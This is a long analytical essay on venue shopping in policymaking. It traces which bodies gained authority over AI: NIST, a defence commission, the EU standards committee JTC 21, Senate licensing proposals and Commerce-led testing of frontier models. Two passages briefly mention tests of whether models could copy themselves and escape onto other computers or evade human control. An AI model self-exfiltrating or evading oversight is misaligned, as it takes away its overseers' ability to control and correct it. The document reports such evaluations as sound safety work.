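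Advocates favoured lawmakers who shared their views, as the theory predicts, but most were also drawn to venues already working on the issue, friendly or not. Groups with fewer resources approached fewer venues. Advocates chose the agencies that carry out policy when sympathetic elected officials could put pressure on those agencies. An agency's own views may therefore matter less to advocates than the views of the politicians who can pressure it.

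Active venues attract lobbying, which makes venue shopping hard to detect. Suppose ten companies lobby a committee the week after it announces a bill. Lobbying records would look the same whether the companies like the committee or dislike it and fear what it will do without them.

Buffardi, Pekkanen and Smith (2015), in *Shopping or Specialization?*, studied nonprofits that said they took part in policymaking, most of which did not think of themselves as advocacy groups. These organisations moved fairly freely between legislatures and executive agencies, and between elected officials and bureaucrats, but they tended to stick to one level of government, whether local, state or federal. Where an organisation worked and where its money came from helped predict its choices, but its age, capacity and structure mostly did not.

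A charity that works in one city and relies on a city grant has an obvious reason to lobby the city. It may have no contacts in Washington and no reason to make any. Moving an issue to a different level of government probably takes a larger or more unusual organisation than moving it from a city council to a city agency.

*A venue‐based approach to understanding advocacy by environmental nonprofits* (2023) examines the tactics that groups use in legislatures, regulatory agencies, courts, ballot campaigns and governors' offices. Earlier research often listed tactics without consistently linking them to the venues where groups used them.

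Federal lobbying disclosures provide a much larger sample, because American lobbyists must report each quarter which federal bodies they contacted on each issue. In more than a million entries from 2008 to 2016, 76% listed Congress, 40% listed an executive agency or the White House, and only 16% listed both branches. Resources made the biggest difference. A large increase in the number of lobbyists working on an issue was associated with a rise of more than 30 percentage points in the likelihood of contacting both branches. Lobbyists were also more likely to lobby the branch whose leaders shared their views, but a comparably large shift in political alignment changed the likelihood of lobbying Congress alone by only about five points.

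These figures suggest that many of the richest groups do not choose among venues, because they can afford to lobby all of them. But the disclosures leave out lobbying through the courts and the work of people who avoid registering. They also record only whom lobbyists contacted, so they cannot be used to tell whether anyone got the policy they wanted, which is what Kaunert and Léonard asked about Europe.

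### A formula for the choice

The simplest version of the shopper's calculation is:

*Expected gain = chance of winning × value of what the venue can grant − cost of trying*

In a hypothetical case, a campaign group can choose between Venue A, a powerful legislature where it has few allies, and Venue B, a friendlier agency that can grant less.

- Venue A: 0.1 × 100 − 5 = 5
- Venue B: 0.4 × 40 − 8 = 8

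The group should choose B, although a win there is worth less than half as much and the attempt costs more.

The group's opponents can make the same calculation. If they follow the group to B and halve its chance of winning, its gain there falls to 0.2 × 40 − 8 = 0. A smaller drop is enough to make A the better choice, as long as the group's chance in B falls below 0.325. A group choosing a venue should therefore consider how quickly its opponents can follow. A venue that is slow or expensive for them to enter may be worth more than one where the group's initial chance of winning is slightly higher.

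The formula assumes that the worst outcome is wasted effort, but the European officials' experience suggests it should also include the chance of ending up worse off. Suppose Venue B also has a one in ten chance of adopting a rule that would leave the group 50 worse off. That lowers the expected gain from B from 8 to 3, so A is better again, even if no opponent has turned up.

A tight budget can also rule out the venue the formula favors. A group with only 6 to spend has to choose A, while a group with 13 can try both, as many well-funded lobbyists do. A group also has almost no chance of winning in a venue that won't take up the issue, however friendly that venue is, which may be why so many charter school advocates went to venues where work was already under way.

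Pralle's campaigners are harder to fit into the formula because they often did not know their chance of winning and cared about things other than the policy. One could add a term for the satisfaction of suing somebody, but with enough such terms the formula would be consistent with any choice. It is more useful as a standard for spotting behaviour that calculation does not explain, such as a group returning year after year to a venue where it always loses.

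### Four questions and a rival explanation

A decision is easy to explain afterwards as venue shopping, because some institution had to make it and somebody usually likes the result. Four questions help identify the real cases.

1. Did the actor state a preference between venues, or act on one?
2. Was another venue available?
3. Was the preference tied to the result that the actor expected?
4. Did policy differ after the venue changed?

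An actor can shop for a venue and still not get the policy it wants, so a case may meet the first three conditions but not the fourth. The European officials preferred the new forums, had national ones available and expected tighter rules, but the asylum laws that followed mostly raised standards for asylum seekers. In the American advertising case, industry plainly preferred another agency to the Food and Drug Administration, but how much it gained is uncertain because nobody knows what the Food and Drug Administration would have done with the power.

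Motive is usually the hardest to establish, because hardly anyone says they want an agency because it will be lenient, and most say it has the right expertise. The timing of a company's support can help reveal its motive. If the company praises an agency's expertise until the agency gets a stricter director, then switches its support to another agency, it was probably thinking about results all along. If it supports the same agency under both strict and lenient directors, habit or a sincere belief in the agency's competence is more likely.

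The effect of a venue change on policy is the difference between what the new venue did and what the old one would have done in the same circumstances. A before-and-after comparison is not enough to measure it, because an accident or an election can change the venue and the policy at the same time. The best evidence of what the old venue would have done is often a draft rule or bill it was already considering.

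A rival explanation is that an issue goes to whoever already has the staff and legal authority to handle it. An official with an urgent problem tends to call the office that can start right away. Lobbyists then follow the issue there, as most of the charter school advocates did, which can look to an outsider as if they had chosen the venue.

If staff and authority determine which agency gets an issue, the best-equipped agency should get it even when the people assigning it dislike what that agency is likely to do. If venue shopping determines the choice, some people will back an agency that lacks the staff or powers and then try to get them for it. The 2026 proposal to put AI testing in ODNI rather than Commerce is hard to explain by existing capacity alone, though the NSA's expertise in hacking may be enough to explain the NSA's role.

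However, an agency may have the right staff today because someone who expected to like its decisions won it a budget five years ago. In that case, the agency's capacity can explain why it got the latest assignment, while venue shopping explains why it had that capacity.

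## Standards bodies and a defense commission as AI's first homes, from 2017

The Biden administration placed its new US AI Safety Institute in NIST, which had already worked on AI standards for several years with little public attention. During those years, a commission created by Congress described AI mainly as a contest with China, which gave defence and intelligence officials a reason to claim authority over it. Europe relied on standards far more than the United States did, and its AI Act leaves a technical committee to decide much of what the law means in practice.

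### How a voluntary standard gets legal force

A technical standard is a written specification that an industry agrees to use, such as the dimensions of a screw thread or the steps for checking a product. Private non-profit organisations write most standards. After someone proposes a project, a working group of experts, whose employers usually pay for their time, writes a draft. Members comment and the group revises until no important party still objects, which is roughly what standards bodies mean by consensus. Then the members vote.

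The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) set up a joint committee on AI, SC 42, in 2017. The members of both bodies are national standards organisations, and each participating country has one vote. An expert generally joins through a national organisation. *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act*, a presentation by Davenport, the convenor of a European working group, tells would-be members to ask their national body to nominate them. A company with offices in ten countries can therefore seek a place in ten delegations.

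A published standard is voluntary, but others can give it force. A buyer can write it into a contract, a court can treat it as evidence of what a careful company would have done, and legislators can reward companies for following it. Colorado's AI law, as enacted in 2024, didn't require companies to follow a recognised framework such as NIST's, but it gave those that did a legal defence if they also found and fixed a violation.

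### NIST gets the standards work

In February 2019 President Trump signed an executive order on maintaining American leadership in AI. It gave NIST six months to plan how the federal government should take part in developing AI standards. The order treated AI mainly as an industry to promote. It mentioned public trust too, largely because people who distrust a technology are slow to adopt it. In its plan, published that August, NIST told agencies to do more standards work but left the private sector in the lead, as American policy on standards generally does.

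Congress gave NIST the more specific task of developing a voluntary framework for managing the risks of AI. The task came from the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, which the leaders of the House Science Committee, Democrat Eddie Bernice Johnson and Republican Frank Lucas, introduced in March 2020. The Act became law on 1 January 2021 as one division of the defence authorisation act, a huge bill that Congress passes every year, often with unrelated measures attached. It created an AI chapter in the U.S. Code but put NIST's duties in a separate section, 278h–1, which is part of NIST's own governing law, so the work no longer depended on a president's order.

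NIST published the framework in January 2023, after receiving about 400 sets of comments from more than 240 organisations. It has four parts, called govern, map, measure and manage. A company that sells hiring software, for instance, would decide who is responsible for the software's risks, work out whom it might harm, test how often it wrongly rejects qualified applicants, and fix the problem or stop selling the product. NIST deliberately left the acceptable level of risk, such as how many wrongful rejections are too many, to the organisation using the framework or to whatever law applied to it.

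The choice of NIST looks more like an issue going to the agency equipped for it than like venue shopping. NIST had been testing face recognition software for about two decades, and no other agency seems to have competed seriously for the job. Companies had reason to be pleased, since NIST cannot issue fines, but it is hard to show that they picked it over a stricter venue because no stricter venue was available.

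### Eric Schmidt's commission

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence had a more obvious political purpose. In 2017 the Chinese government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. The following March, Elise Stefanik, a Republican who chaired a House Armed Services subcommittee, introduced a bill to create the commission, and Congress included it in that year's defence authorisation act.

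The leaders of six congressional committees chose 12 of the 15 commissioners. The defence secretary chose two and the commerce secretary one. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired the commission, with Robert Work, a former deputy defence secretary, as vice chair. Other members came from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle had all bid for the same large Pentagon cloud computing contract, so they had useful knowledge of the technology but also an interest in how much the military spent on it.

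At first, the commission did much of its work in private. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, sued, and a federal judge ruled in 2019 that the commission had to answer requests for its records. In 2020 the same judge ruled that it also had to open its meetings to the public. The group used a court to change how the commission worked, which takes less effort than moving the issue to a different venue.

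In its final report, in March 2021, the commission warned that the United States was not prepared to defend itself or compete in the AI era. It wanted the armed forces to be ready for AI by 2025 and federal spending on non-military AI research to reach $32 billion a year by 2026. It called for the United States to stay two generations ahead of China in making computer chips, partly through tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment. It also recommended a new White House technology council under the vice president.

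The commission was temporary and could only make recommendations. In 2022, Congress approved large subsidies for domestic chip factories, and the Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced chips and chipmaking tools to China. Both measures were broadly what the commission had wanted, but it would be wrong to credit it with either, because many others had wanted them too and chip shortages during the pandemic had made the subsidies much easier to win support for. Its more distinctive contribution was probably the image of AI as a contest with a military rival. That image gives the armed services and intelligence committees at least as good a claim to AI as the Commerce Department and the science committees, which would be the natural choice if AI were seen as an industry.

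The standards and defense images of AI overlapped in practice. Schmidt's commission wanted NIST to supply standards and tools for judging whether AI systems were reliable, and Congress passed the civilian AI statute of 2020 as part of a defense bill.

### Europe gives the details to a committee

Since 1985 the European Union has usually limited its product safety laws to essential requirements and asked standards bodies to supply the details. The AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, applies this method to "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, policing or critical infrastructure. Its requirements include risk management, representative data and human oversight, but it gives little detail on what would satisfy them.

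In May 2023 the European Commission, the EU's executive, asked two private bodies to write the standards: the European Committee for Standardization (CEN) and its electrical counterpart, CENELEC. It left out a third body, ETSI, which specialises in telecommunications. *Bias baked in* (2025), an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, reports that officials thought American and Chinese companies had gained the upper hand in ETSI, which would make the Commission's choice a case of venue shopping.

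The work went to JTC 21, a joint committee that CEN and CENELEC had founded in 2021. Its working groups write the drafts. National standards bodies then consult their own committees, and anyone can comment during a public enquiry before the national bodies vote. Commission officials attend meetings and explain the law but do not draft. When a standard is finished, they check it against the AI Act and, if it passes, publish a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. It then becomes a harmonised standard, and companies that follow it are presumed to meet the requirements it covers.

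A company may ignore the standard and prove compliance another way, but that is riskier and probably more expensive. Most providers of high-risk systems also assess their own compliance. Much of what an inspector might otherwise judge therefore depends on the wording of the standard. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2016 that harmonised standards are part of EU law. In 2024 it ruled that the public interest required their disclosure, although standards bodies normally sell them.

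### Who sits on the committee

CEN and CENELEC do not publish the names of JTC 21's members. Corporate Europe Observatory searched LinkedIn and other public sources and found 143 people who appeared to belong to the committee. Of these, 55% worked for companies (54 people) or consultancies (24). Universities and think tanks accounted for 23 people, or 16%, and civil society for 13, or 9%. Nearly a quarter of the company representatives worked for American corporations, including four each from Microsoft and IBM. Huawei also had four.

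The list was incomplete, since the Commission said there were more than 200 experts. Corporate Europe Observatory saw no reason to think that self-reporting favoured one group, but consultants have more incentive than civil servants to advertise their committee work on LinkedIn.

In its February 2026 reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the European Commission cited a contrary count. Civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts in a March 2025 questionnaire. In the LinkedIn sample, only 45% of the experts worked for neither a company nor a consultancy. Even if all of them belonged to those groups, the share would be below half, but it would rise to 62% if the 24 consultants had also described themselves as independent. Much of the disagreement may depend on how one classifies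 consultants, who do not have to declare publicly who is paying them.

The numbers also don't show differences in influence. Trade unions, consumer groups, environmental groups and small businesses have EU-funded representatives on the committee, but these representatives cannot vote, unlike the national delegations. When Corporate Europe Observatory investigated, Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three of those delegations. This does not give Microsoft three votes, because a head of delegation has to present the position that the national body has agreed, but Microsoft's employees are present when that position is formed. One anonymous expert described people from seven countries who voiced similar opinions and turned out to have the same line manager.

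However, the small businesses' organisation leads the working group on risk management and quality management, two of the most important subjects, and the European trade union confederation leads the group on inclusiveness. The Commission funds the four organisations' standards work on all subjects, with grants averaging from €366,000 a year for the unions to €1.65 million for small businesses.

### Engineers and value judgments

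Critics object to the committee's task as well as its membership. Earlier harmonised standards dealt with matters such as whether a toy would catch fire. The AI Act also asks for protection of fundamental rights, and Article 9 requires the risk that remains after a company has taken precautions to be "acceptable". According to *Standardised bias?*, an article on the role of standards bodies in the Act, the committee can either settle such questions itself, for which it arguably lacks legitimacy, or seek agreement among people whose interests conflict, which may be impossible. The ombudsman's office made a similar point in *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence*, which referred to "broader discretionary choices" about how companies should design and use high-risk systems.

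The Commission replied that turning legal requirements into specifications takes "highly technical profiles and industry expertise", and that companies will be the main users of the specifications. Natalia Giorgi, who represents the trade unions in standards work, acknowledged to Corporate Europe Observatory that including all the technical details in the law would make it even more complex, but said that private organisations should not make decisions about fundamental rights.

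The Commission's argument is much stronger for methods of measurement than for limits on what is acceptable. Engineers at a company that makes hiring software know how to measure whether it rejects women more often than equally qualified men, but they have no special authority to decide how large a gap the public should tolerate. The committee may avoid that decision by specifying steps rather than results, as standards often do. A company can then follow every step and still sell a discriminatory product, because it sets the limit itself, as it openly does under NIST's framework.

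The European Commission is another possible venue. Karen Yeung and a co-author, Shaw, argue that it should take charge of politically contested digital standards by issuing "common specifications", according to the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*. The AI Act allows this, but the Commission told the ombudsman that it had no such plans for the moment, though it would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate.

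The inquiry followed a complaint from Corporate Europe Observatory, which wanted the members' affiliations and the committee's minutes made public. On 25 November 2026, the ombudsman found no maladministration, as her office reported in *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026). She concluded that the Commission reviewed the substance of standards properly but urged it to press the standards bodies to be more open.

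### Two committees for one subject

Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, asked whether the world should have one AI organisation or many, and looked for answers in the history of trade, environmental and arms agreements. One difficulty they foresaw with having many was that governments and companies could choose where to engage. They call this forum shopping, the usual term in international relations for what Baumgartner and Jones called venue shopping. It includes abandoning an organisation, creating a new one, and working in several at once to make them compete.

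Moving an issue from one forum to another may do good or harm. Campaigners against landmines, frustrated with slow negotiations in one forum, moved to another and won a treaty banning them. In 2019, activists were threatening to do the same with autonomous weapons. But rich countries moved intellectual property rules from a UN trade body to a specialised UN agency and then to the World Trade Organization, over the protests of poorer countries. Success usually depends on power, and most of the successful cases have been American.

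A single organisation would not necessarily be safer. It could take years to create, and a lobbyist would need to capture only one body. But many bodies favour those who can afford to send people to all of them. Cihon and colleagues did not settle which effect would be stronger in AI.

JTC 21 soon had a dispute of this kind over ISO/IEC 42001, the international committee SC 42's standard for managing AI inside an organisation. An expert who sat on both committees told Corporate Europe Observatory that there was "a big push from the US, from Big Tech" to use it for the AI Act's requirement that providers have a quality management system. A Microsoft employee had edited the standard and was also the European editor for the subject.

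The international standard suited companies better because it treated risk as risk to the organisation, so a company could have weighed harm to people's rights against its own opportunities and profits. The AI Act, by contrast, is concerned with risk to health, safety and fundamental rights. The Commission ruled the standard unsuitable, and JTC 21 went through it line by line, keeping what it could and rewriting the rest. The dispute over the standard delayed work on quality management by more than a year.

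This is a better example of venue shopping than anything in NIST's early history. Two venues were available, and companies reportedly preferred the one whose text would be less strict. That account relies heavily on anonymous insiders, though, and a company that sells in many countries has a legitimate reason to want one standard for all of them. The push failed because the Commission, which had the final decision on legal force, would not accept the substitute.

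The international committee still had considerable influence over the other drafts. Corporate Europe Observatory found that more than a third of the standards planned in JTC 21's published work programme closely resembled international ones. Groups representing consumers and workers had no automatic right to attend the international committee, and attending would have roughly doubled their costs. Cihon and colleagues had warned that fragmentation would put this burden on civil society.

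### Missed deadlines and new dates

The Commission first wanted the standards by April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed that date and then an extended one in August. The dispute over the international standard was one cause. A dozen officials who reviewed all the drafts in February 2025 also found fault with how detailed the requirements were and how the standards fitted together. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that the CEN-CENELEC Technical Board made two decisions in autumn 2025 to support the committee's work. In October the two bodies also agreed that the most delayed drafts could skip the usual final vote if they did well at the enquiry stage.

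By then most of the high-risk rules were due to apply in less than a year, and companies lacked the standards meant to guide compliance. In November 2025 the Commission proposed changes to the Act in its digital omnibus package. It wanted the rules to start a set time after it confirmed that standards or other guidance were ready, with a final date in case they never were. That would have given a private committee a good deal of control over when the law took effect. Parliament and the national governments chose fixed dates instead.

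| High-risk systems | Original start | New start |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring and policing | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dates from 8 July 2026, less than four weeks before the first deadline. Its preamble attributes the delay to late standards and the slow creation of national authorities to enforce the Act. The choice of venue therefore affected the outcome, at least in timing. A law that already contained its technical details would not have had to wait for a committee, though it might well have taken longer to pass.

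Some people interviewed by Corporate Europe Observatory suspected large technology companies of deliberately causing delays to keep the work at the international level, but they offered no documents to prove it. The delay did give more time to companies that wanted it. But writing standards to protect fundamental rights was new and difficult, which is enough to explain some of the delay, and smaller companies had little to gain from another year of uncertainty.

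The quality management standard, the subject of the dispute with the international committee, appeared first. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication in July. It took legal effect on 14 October, after the Commission published its reference, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) reports that the consumer organisation ANEC contributed from the beginning and argued for clear requirements to strengthen consumer protection and accountability. So a group without a vote can take part in the drafting, though it is hard to tell how much ANEC changed the text.

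The other standards were still being prepared in October 2026, according to *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that the European Parliament's research service keeps up to date. None of them covers general-purpose models, which include frontier models, because the Commission had not yet requested standards for them. The Commission instead points developers of these models to a voluntary code of practice, but developers who follow it are not presumed to have complied with the law.

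## A new regulator or an existing department, 2023 to 2024

NIST published its voluntary framework two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and by spring 2023 senators of both parties were asking whether AI needed its own regulator. At a Senate hearing on 16 May, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked for a new agency, but IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, Christina Montgomery, said she didn't think there should be one. *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023) reproduces their exchanges with the senators. Nine days after the hearing, Microsoft published a blueprint for regulation. In June, Google and Anthropic sent comments to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency that had asked how to hold AI developers accountable.

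Safety groups joined in. The Future of Life Institute had called in March for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. In July, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research group, led the paper *Frontier AI Regulation*, with co-authors at OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

| Who | Preferred home | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A new agency | License models above a capability threshold and withdraw licences |
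| Microsoft | A new regulator for the most capable models; existing agencies for applications | License training, release and data centres |
| Google | Existing regulators, with technical advice from NIST | Apply each sector's rules to AI |
| IBM | Existing regulators, with a federal centre of AI experts to advise them | Regulate risky uses of AI |
| Anthropic | NIST, with NTIA as a possible coordinator | Measure what models can do and develop tests |
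| Future of Life Institute | National licensing and auditing, plus an international body | Make developers prove that a model is fit to release |
| GovAI and co-authors | Left open | Set standards, require registration and possibly license models |

### The case for a licensing agency

When Senator John Kennedy asked for specific reforms, Altman proposed an agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities". Models would have to pass tests before release, including one of whether they could copy themselves and escape onto other computers, and outside experts would audit the results. He said OpenAI had been open about the technology's downsides and wanted an agency for that reason. But he told another senator that the licences were meant for systems much more powerful than those then on sale. OpenAI could therefore support strict regulation that would not apply to its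 existing products.

A licence would also have been easier for OpenAI to get than for most developers. The company had spent more than six months testing its GPT-4 model before release, and a start-up would have had to build that capacity. Free-market critics said a single agency would strengthen established companies, according to the Washington Examiner's *A ‘Department of AI’?* But Altman's threshold would have exempted most small developers, and an agency that could withdraw licences would have been a bigger threat to OpenAI than to almost anyone else.

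OpenAI's actions elsewhere are better evidence of its motives. *Time* reported in June 2023 that the company had privately urged EU officials in 2022 not to treat general-purpose systems as high-risk in themselves. In May 2025, Altman told the Senate that he wanted "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down", which Fortune (2025) called "worlds away" from his earlier testimony. The reversal suggests that OpenAI's support for a licensing agency was never firm, though politics had changed a good deal by then and Altman may have been sincere in 2023.

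Several senators supported a new agency anyway. The law firm Pillsbury listed the Democrats Richard Durbin, Peter Welch and Cory Booker and the Republican Lindsey Graham. Graham's model was the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which took over the regulation of civilian reactors when Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission. He said nobody can simply decide to build a nuclear plant, and he thought AI developers should need a licence too. Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, wondered whether AI would turn out more like the printing press or the atom bomb. Each comparison suggests a different venue, since few people would want an agency to license printing presses.

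Microsoft endorsed Altman's proposal and extended it to data centres. Its blueprint would have let developers train and run the most capable models only in licensed facilities that met requirements for cybersecurity, physical security and possibly export controls. Microsoft argued that society should not rely on developers' self-restraint, because some people would misuse AI and others would underestimate the dangers. The company had invested $10 billion in OpenAI (Bloomberg Law, *Microsoft Calls for a New US Agency and Licensing for AI*, 2023), and it sold cloud computing from the kind of data centre likely to get a licence. The blueprint called for several licensed vendors and allowed model developers to run their own facilities, though few companies could have afforded to do so.

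In September 2023 Hawley and the subcommittee's Democratic chair, Richard Blumenthal, proposed an independent licensing body along these lines. Microsoft's president told them that legislation had a "critical role" in effective oversight of AI (Smith 2023, *Developing and Deploying AI Responsibly*).

The Future of Life Institute's *FLI response to CAIS Statement on AI Risk* (2023) also asked for licensing, but starting earlier in a model's development. Auditors would have examined a developer's safety and security plans before any large training run, and the developer would have had to prove that the finished system was suitable for release. The institute had no product to protect, but it had a strong policy preference. It had already requested a pause, and a regulator that puts the burden of proof on developers can achieve something close to that by delaying a model until it is convinced.

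### The case for existing agencies

IBM argued that AI is a tool whose danger depends on its use. In her written evidence, *Testimony of Christina Montgomery, Chief Privacy and Trust Officer, IBM*, Montgomery (2023) compared AI to a wrench, which can help build a desk or an aeroplane, although the two products have quite different safety rules. In *Why a single AI regulator just won’t work*, published in The Hill, she pointed out that the Federal Railroad Administration already understands railways, that a new AI agency would not, and that creating one would take years. To advise the existing regulators, she proposed a centre of experts in the White House science office or the General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's purchasing.

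Montgomery denied that corporate self-interest motivated IBM's position. Rules about uses would have put many of the duties on whoever deployed an AI system, often IBM's customers, and IBM had announced a new AI platform a week before the hearing. But IBM had argued for regulating uses since at least 2020, before ChatGPT, so it didn't invent the position to stop a licensing agency. It also wanted obligations, including mandatory impact assessments for risky uses and disclosure of training data. When Graham pressed her, Montgomery conceded that some tools might need a licence.

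The weak point in her argument, as Senator Chris Coons pointed out, was that the existing regulators lacked money and many of the legal powers they would need. Google wanted "a central agency like NIST" to inform the regulators of each sector, which its president of global affairs, Kent Walker, called a hub-and-spoke model. He said AI would affect so many industries that the country needed regulators who understood each one, according to OnMSFT's *Google suggests a hub and spoke framework towards regulating AI*. Google's proposal had a similar problem, because NIST could not make the regulators act on its advice.

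Google had commercial reasons to prefer this arrangement. A company with products in health, advertising and self-driving cars would deal with several regulators it already knew, and none of them could block its most advanced models from every use. Google was also behind OpenAI in chatbots, and a licensing system designed around OpenAI's ideas could have kept it behind. According to Axios' *NTIA calls for high-risk AI audits* (2024), Microsoft and OpenAI had led much of Washington's discussion of AI, and NTIA's work gave competitors such as Google and Meta a chance to be heard. Google later moved closer to supporting a specialised regulator. Tech Policy Press' *Google’s AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* describes Google's plan for an industry-funded organisation, supervised by a federal agency, that would set standards for frontier models.

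Consumer Reports thought the Federal Trade Commission was the agency best suited to handle AI. Hardly anyone else seems to have asked for an existing agency that could take companies to court.

Anthropic asked for much less than OpenAI did. In *An AI Policy Tool for Today*, published in April 2023, the company called for more funding for NIST's work on measuring AI, arguing that governments need to be able to measure AI before they can regulate it. Co-founder Jack Clark said in VentureBeat's *As AI risk grows, Anthropic calls for NIST funding boost* that the government could do this immediately and that it "doesn't require anything too wild". Better public tests would have helped Anthropic, which advertised its safety work, and more funding for NIST would not have placed new restrictions on the company. But the proposal also left room for regulation later, which probably explains why people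 who disagreed about licensing could support it.

### Why Biden used the Commerce Department

President Biden could not create the agency that Altman wanted, because only Congress can set up a regulator with the power to forbid a product, and Congress was far from agreement. But Biden could give existing departments new instructions. On 30 October 2023 he signed Executive Order 14110, which gave the main work on frontier models to the Department of Commerce.

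President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI told the Commerce Department to use the Defense Production Act to make developers report on their most powerful models, including how they trained the models, how they protected them from theft and what they found in safety tests. Congress passed the act in 1950, during the Korean War. It is best known for letting the government put its own orders ahead of other customers', but it also allows officials to demand information from companies to assess the industries that national defence depends on. BIS, Commerce's export control bureau, already ran compulsory surveys under the act.

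The reporting rule applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, about five times what the research group Epoch AI estimates OpenAI used for GPT-4. It also covered models trained mainly on biological data, at a threshold a thousand times lower. Commerce could change both figures. Microsoft had suggested much the same approach, starting with a threshold based on computing power and later replacing it with one based on capabilities. It had also asked for advance notice of large training runs and for identity checks on cloud customers. The order included versions of both, though its identity checks covered only foreign customers. It did not include the licences Microsoft had wanted. Other people had proposed similar measures, so Microsoft was not solely responsible for the ones the order adopted.

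The other reason to use Commerce was NIST, which had the framework and staff who worked on AI testing. The White House could therefore start work without waiting for a new statute or organisation. Under the order, NIST was to write guidelines on red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws.

These practical advantages explain the choice better than venue shopping does, though Commerce was not the only option. The Energy Department had supercomputers and scientists with security clearances, and the order required it to develop tests for nuclear, chemical and biological dangers. The order also assigned Homeland Security work on critical infrastructure. But Energy could not easily have taken over the company surveys that Commerce already ran, and neither department had NIST's experience of writing guidance for industry.

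The choice of legal tool limited the policy. The government could require a company to hand over its test results, but the reporting rules did not let officials stop a release if the results were alarming. Republican critics nevertheless thought Biden had stretched a law meant for defence emergencies. In September 2024, BIS proposed turning the requirement into quarterly reports, but it had not finished the rule when Biden left office.

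### An institute with a dozen staff

Two days after Biden signed the order, Vice President Kamala Harris announced the US AI Safety Institute in a speech in London. She was in Britain for the government's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024), in *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, trace this kind of institute to a British taskforce created that April. They describe the American and British institutes as technical bodies without regulatory powers, whose main job was to test advanced models. The American one had $10 million and about a dozen staff in 2024, while Britain had committed about £100 million to its own.

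The institute was part of NIST, but its legal authority came from the requirements of Order 14110, according to the Future of Life Institute. The president's budget requested $82.7 million for it in 2025. The institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, had worked on the order at the White House. Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, became its head of AI safety in April 2024. He had founded the Alignment Research Center, which had tested whether GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude could evade human control.

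In December 2023, Republican and Democratic leaders of the House Science Committee, which oversees NIST, had already written to the agency's director about the institute's plans to fund research by outside groups. They complained that NIST had not announced an open competition for the money. They also said that AI safety researchers disagreed about basic definitions and often cited one another's work without enough scrutiny from other experts. *Politico* reported that the concern was partly about RAND, a think tank that had taken large grants from Open Philanthropy, a foundation worried about catastrophic risks from AI. NIST replied that it had not decided on any awards and was considering a competitive process.

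The committee feared that a small research community, rather than industry as is usually the worry, would gain too much influence over a new public body. Its point about open competition was reasonable, whatever the quality of RAND's work. But the committee did not suggest moving the institute out of NIST. Its Republican chairman, Frank Lucas, had co-sponsored the 2020 law that gave NIST its AI duties, and the committee would probably have lost oversight of the institute to another committee if it had moved to another department.

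In its March 2024 report, NTIA backed more funding for the institute. Many of those who sent it comments wanted the federal government to do much more, according to NTIA's *Increase Federal Government Role* (2024). They cited medical device approvals, car safety standards and company audits as precedents, all of which involve agencies with legal powers the institute lacked.

### The Senate considers four homes

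In April 2024 Republican senators Mitt Romney and Jerry Moran, Democrat Jack Reed and independent Angus King published a framework for dealing with only the most extreme risks from AI. They were concerned that somebody might use a model to make a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon or to carry out a serious cyberattack. The framework would have required developers to tell the government before training the largest models, protect them from theft and get a licence before release. The senators listed four options for which body could oversee these requirements.

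- **A new interagency body**, similar to the committee that reviews foreign investment in American companies. It could draw on several departments.
- **The Commerce Department**, which could use both NIST and BIS.
- **The Energy Department**, because of its national laboratories, its computing expertise and its experience with nuclear secrets.
- **A new agency**, since the risks did not fit neatly within any existing agency's responsibilities.

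Politicians rarely compare venues so openly. These politicians settled the powers first and then asked who should have them, so none of the four options was obviously a way to weaken the policy.

The senators, joined by Democrat Maggie Hassan, chose Commerce when they introduced their bill on 19 December. It would have created an AI Safety Review Office there, in effect a new regulator inside an existing department. By then Commerce had been dealing with frontier developers for more than a year, which may have made the decision easier. Congress ended its session two weeks later, Romney retired and the bill died. The senators had introduced it too late to show whether Commerce was a more popular choice than the alternatives.

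### Three testers and one point of contact

In his national security memorandum on AI of 24 October 2024, Biden instead divided the testing of frontier models among three agencies, largely according to their expertise.

| Agency | Testing role |
|---|---|
| Commerce, through the AI Safety Institute | Voluntary testing before and after release, and the main point of contact for developers |
| NSA | Classified tests of whether models could help with cyberattacks |
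| Energy, mainly through its nuclear security agency | Classified tests for nuclear and radiological risks |

Within 180 days, the institute was supposed to try to test at least two frontier models before their release. It would also examine cyber and biological dangers, so its work overlapped with the NSA's, but the NSA could use classified knowledge of real attacks. The Departments of Energy and Homeland Security would work with the institute on plans for classified tests for chemical and biological risks.

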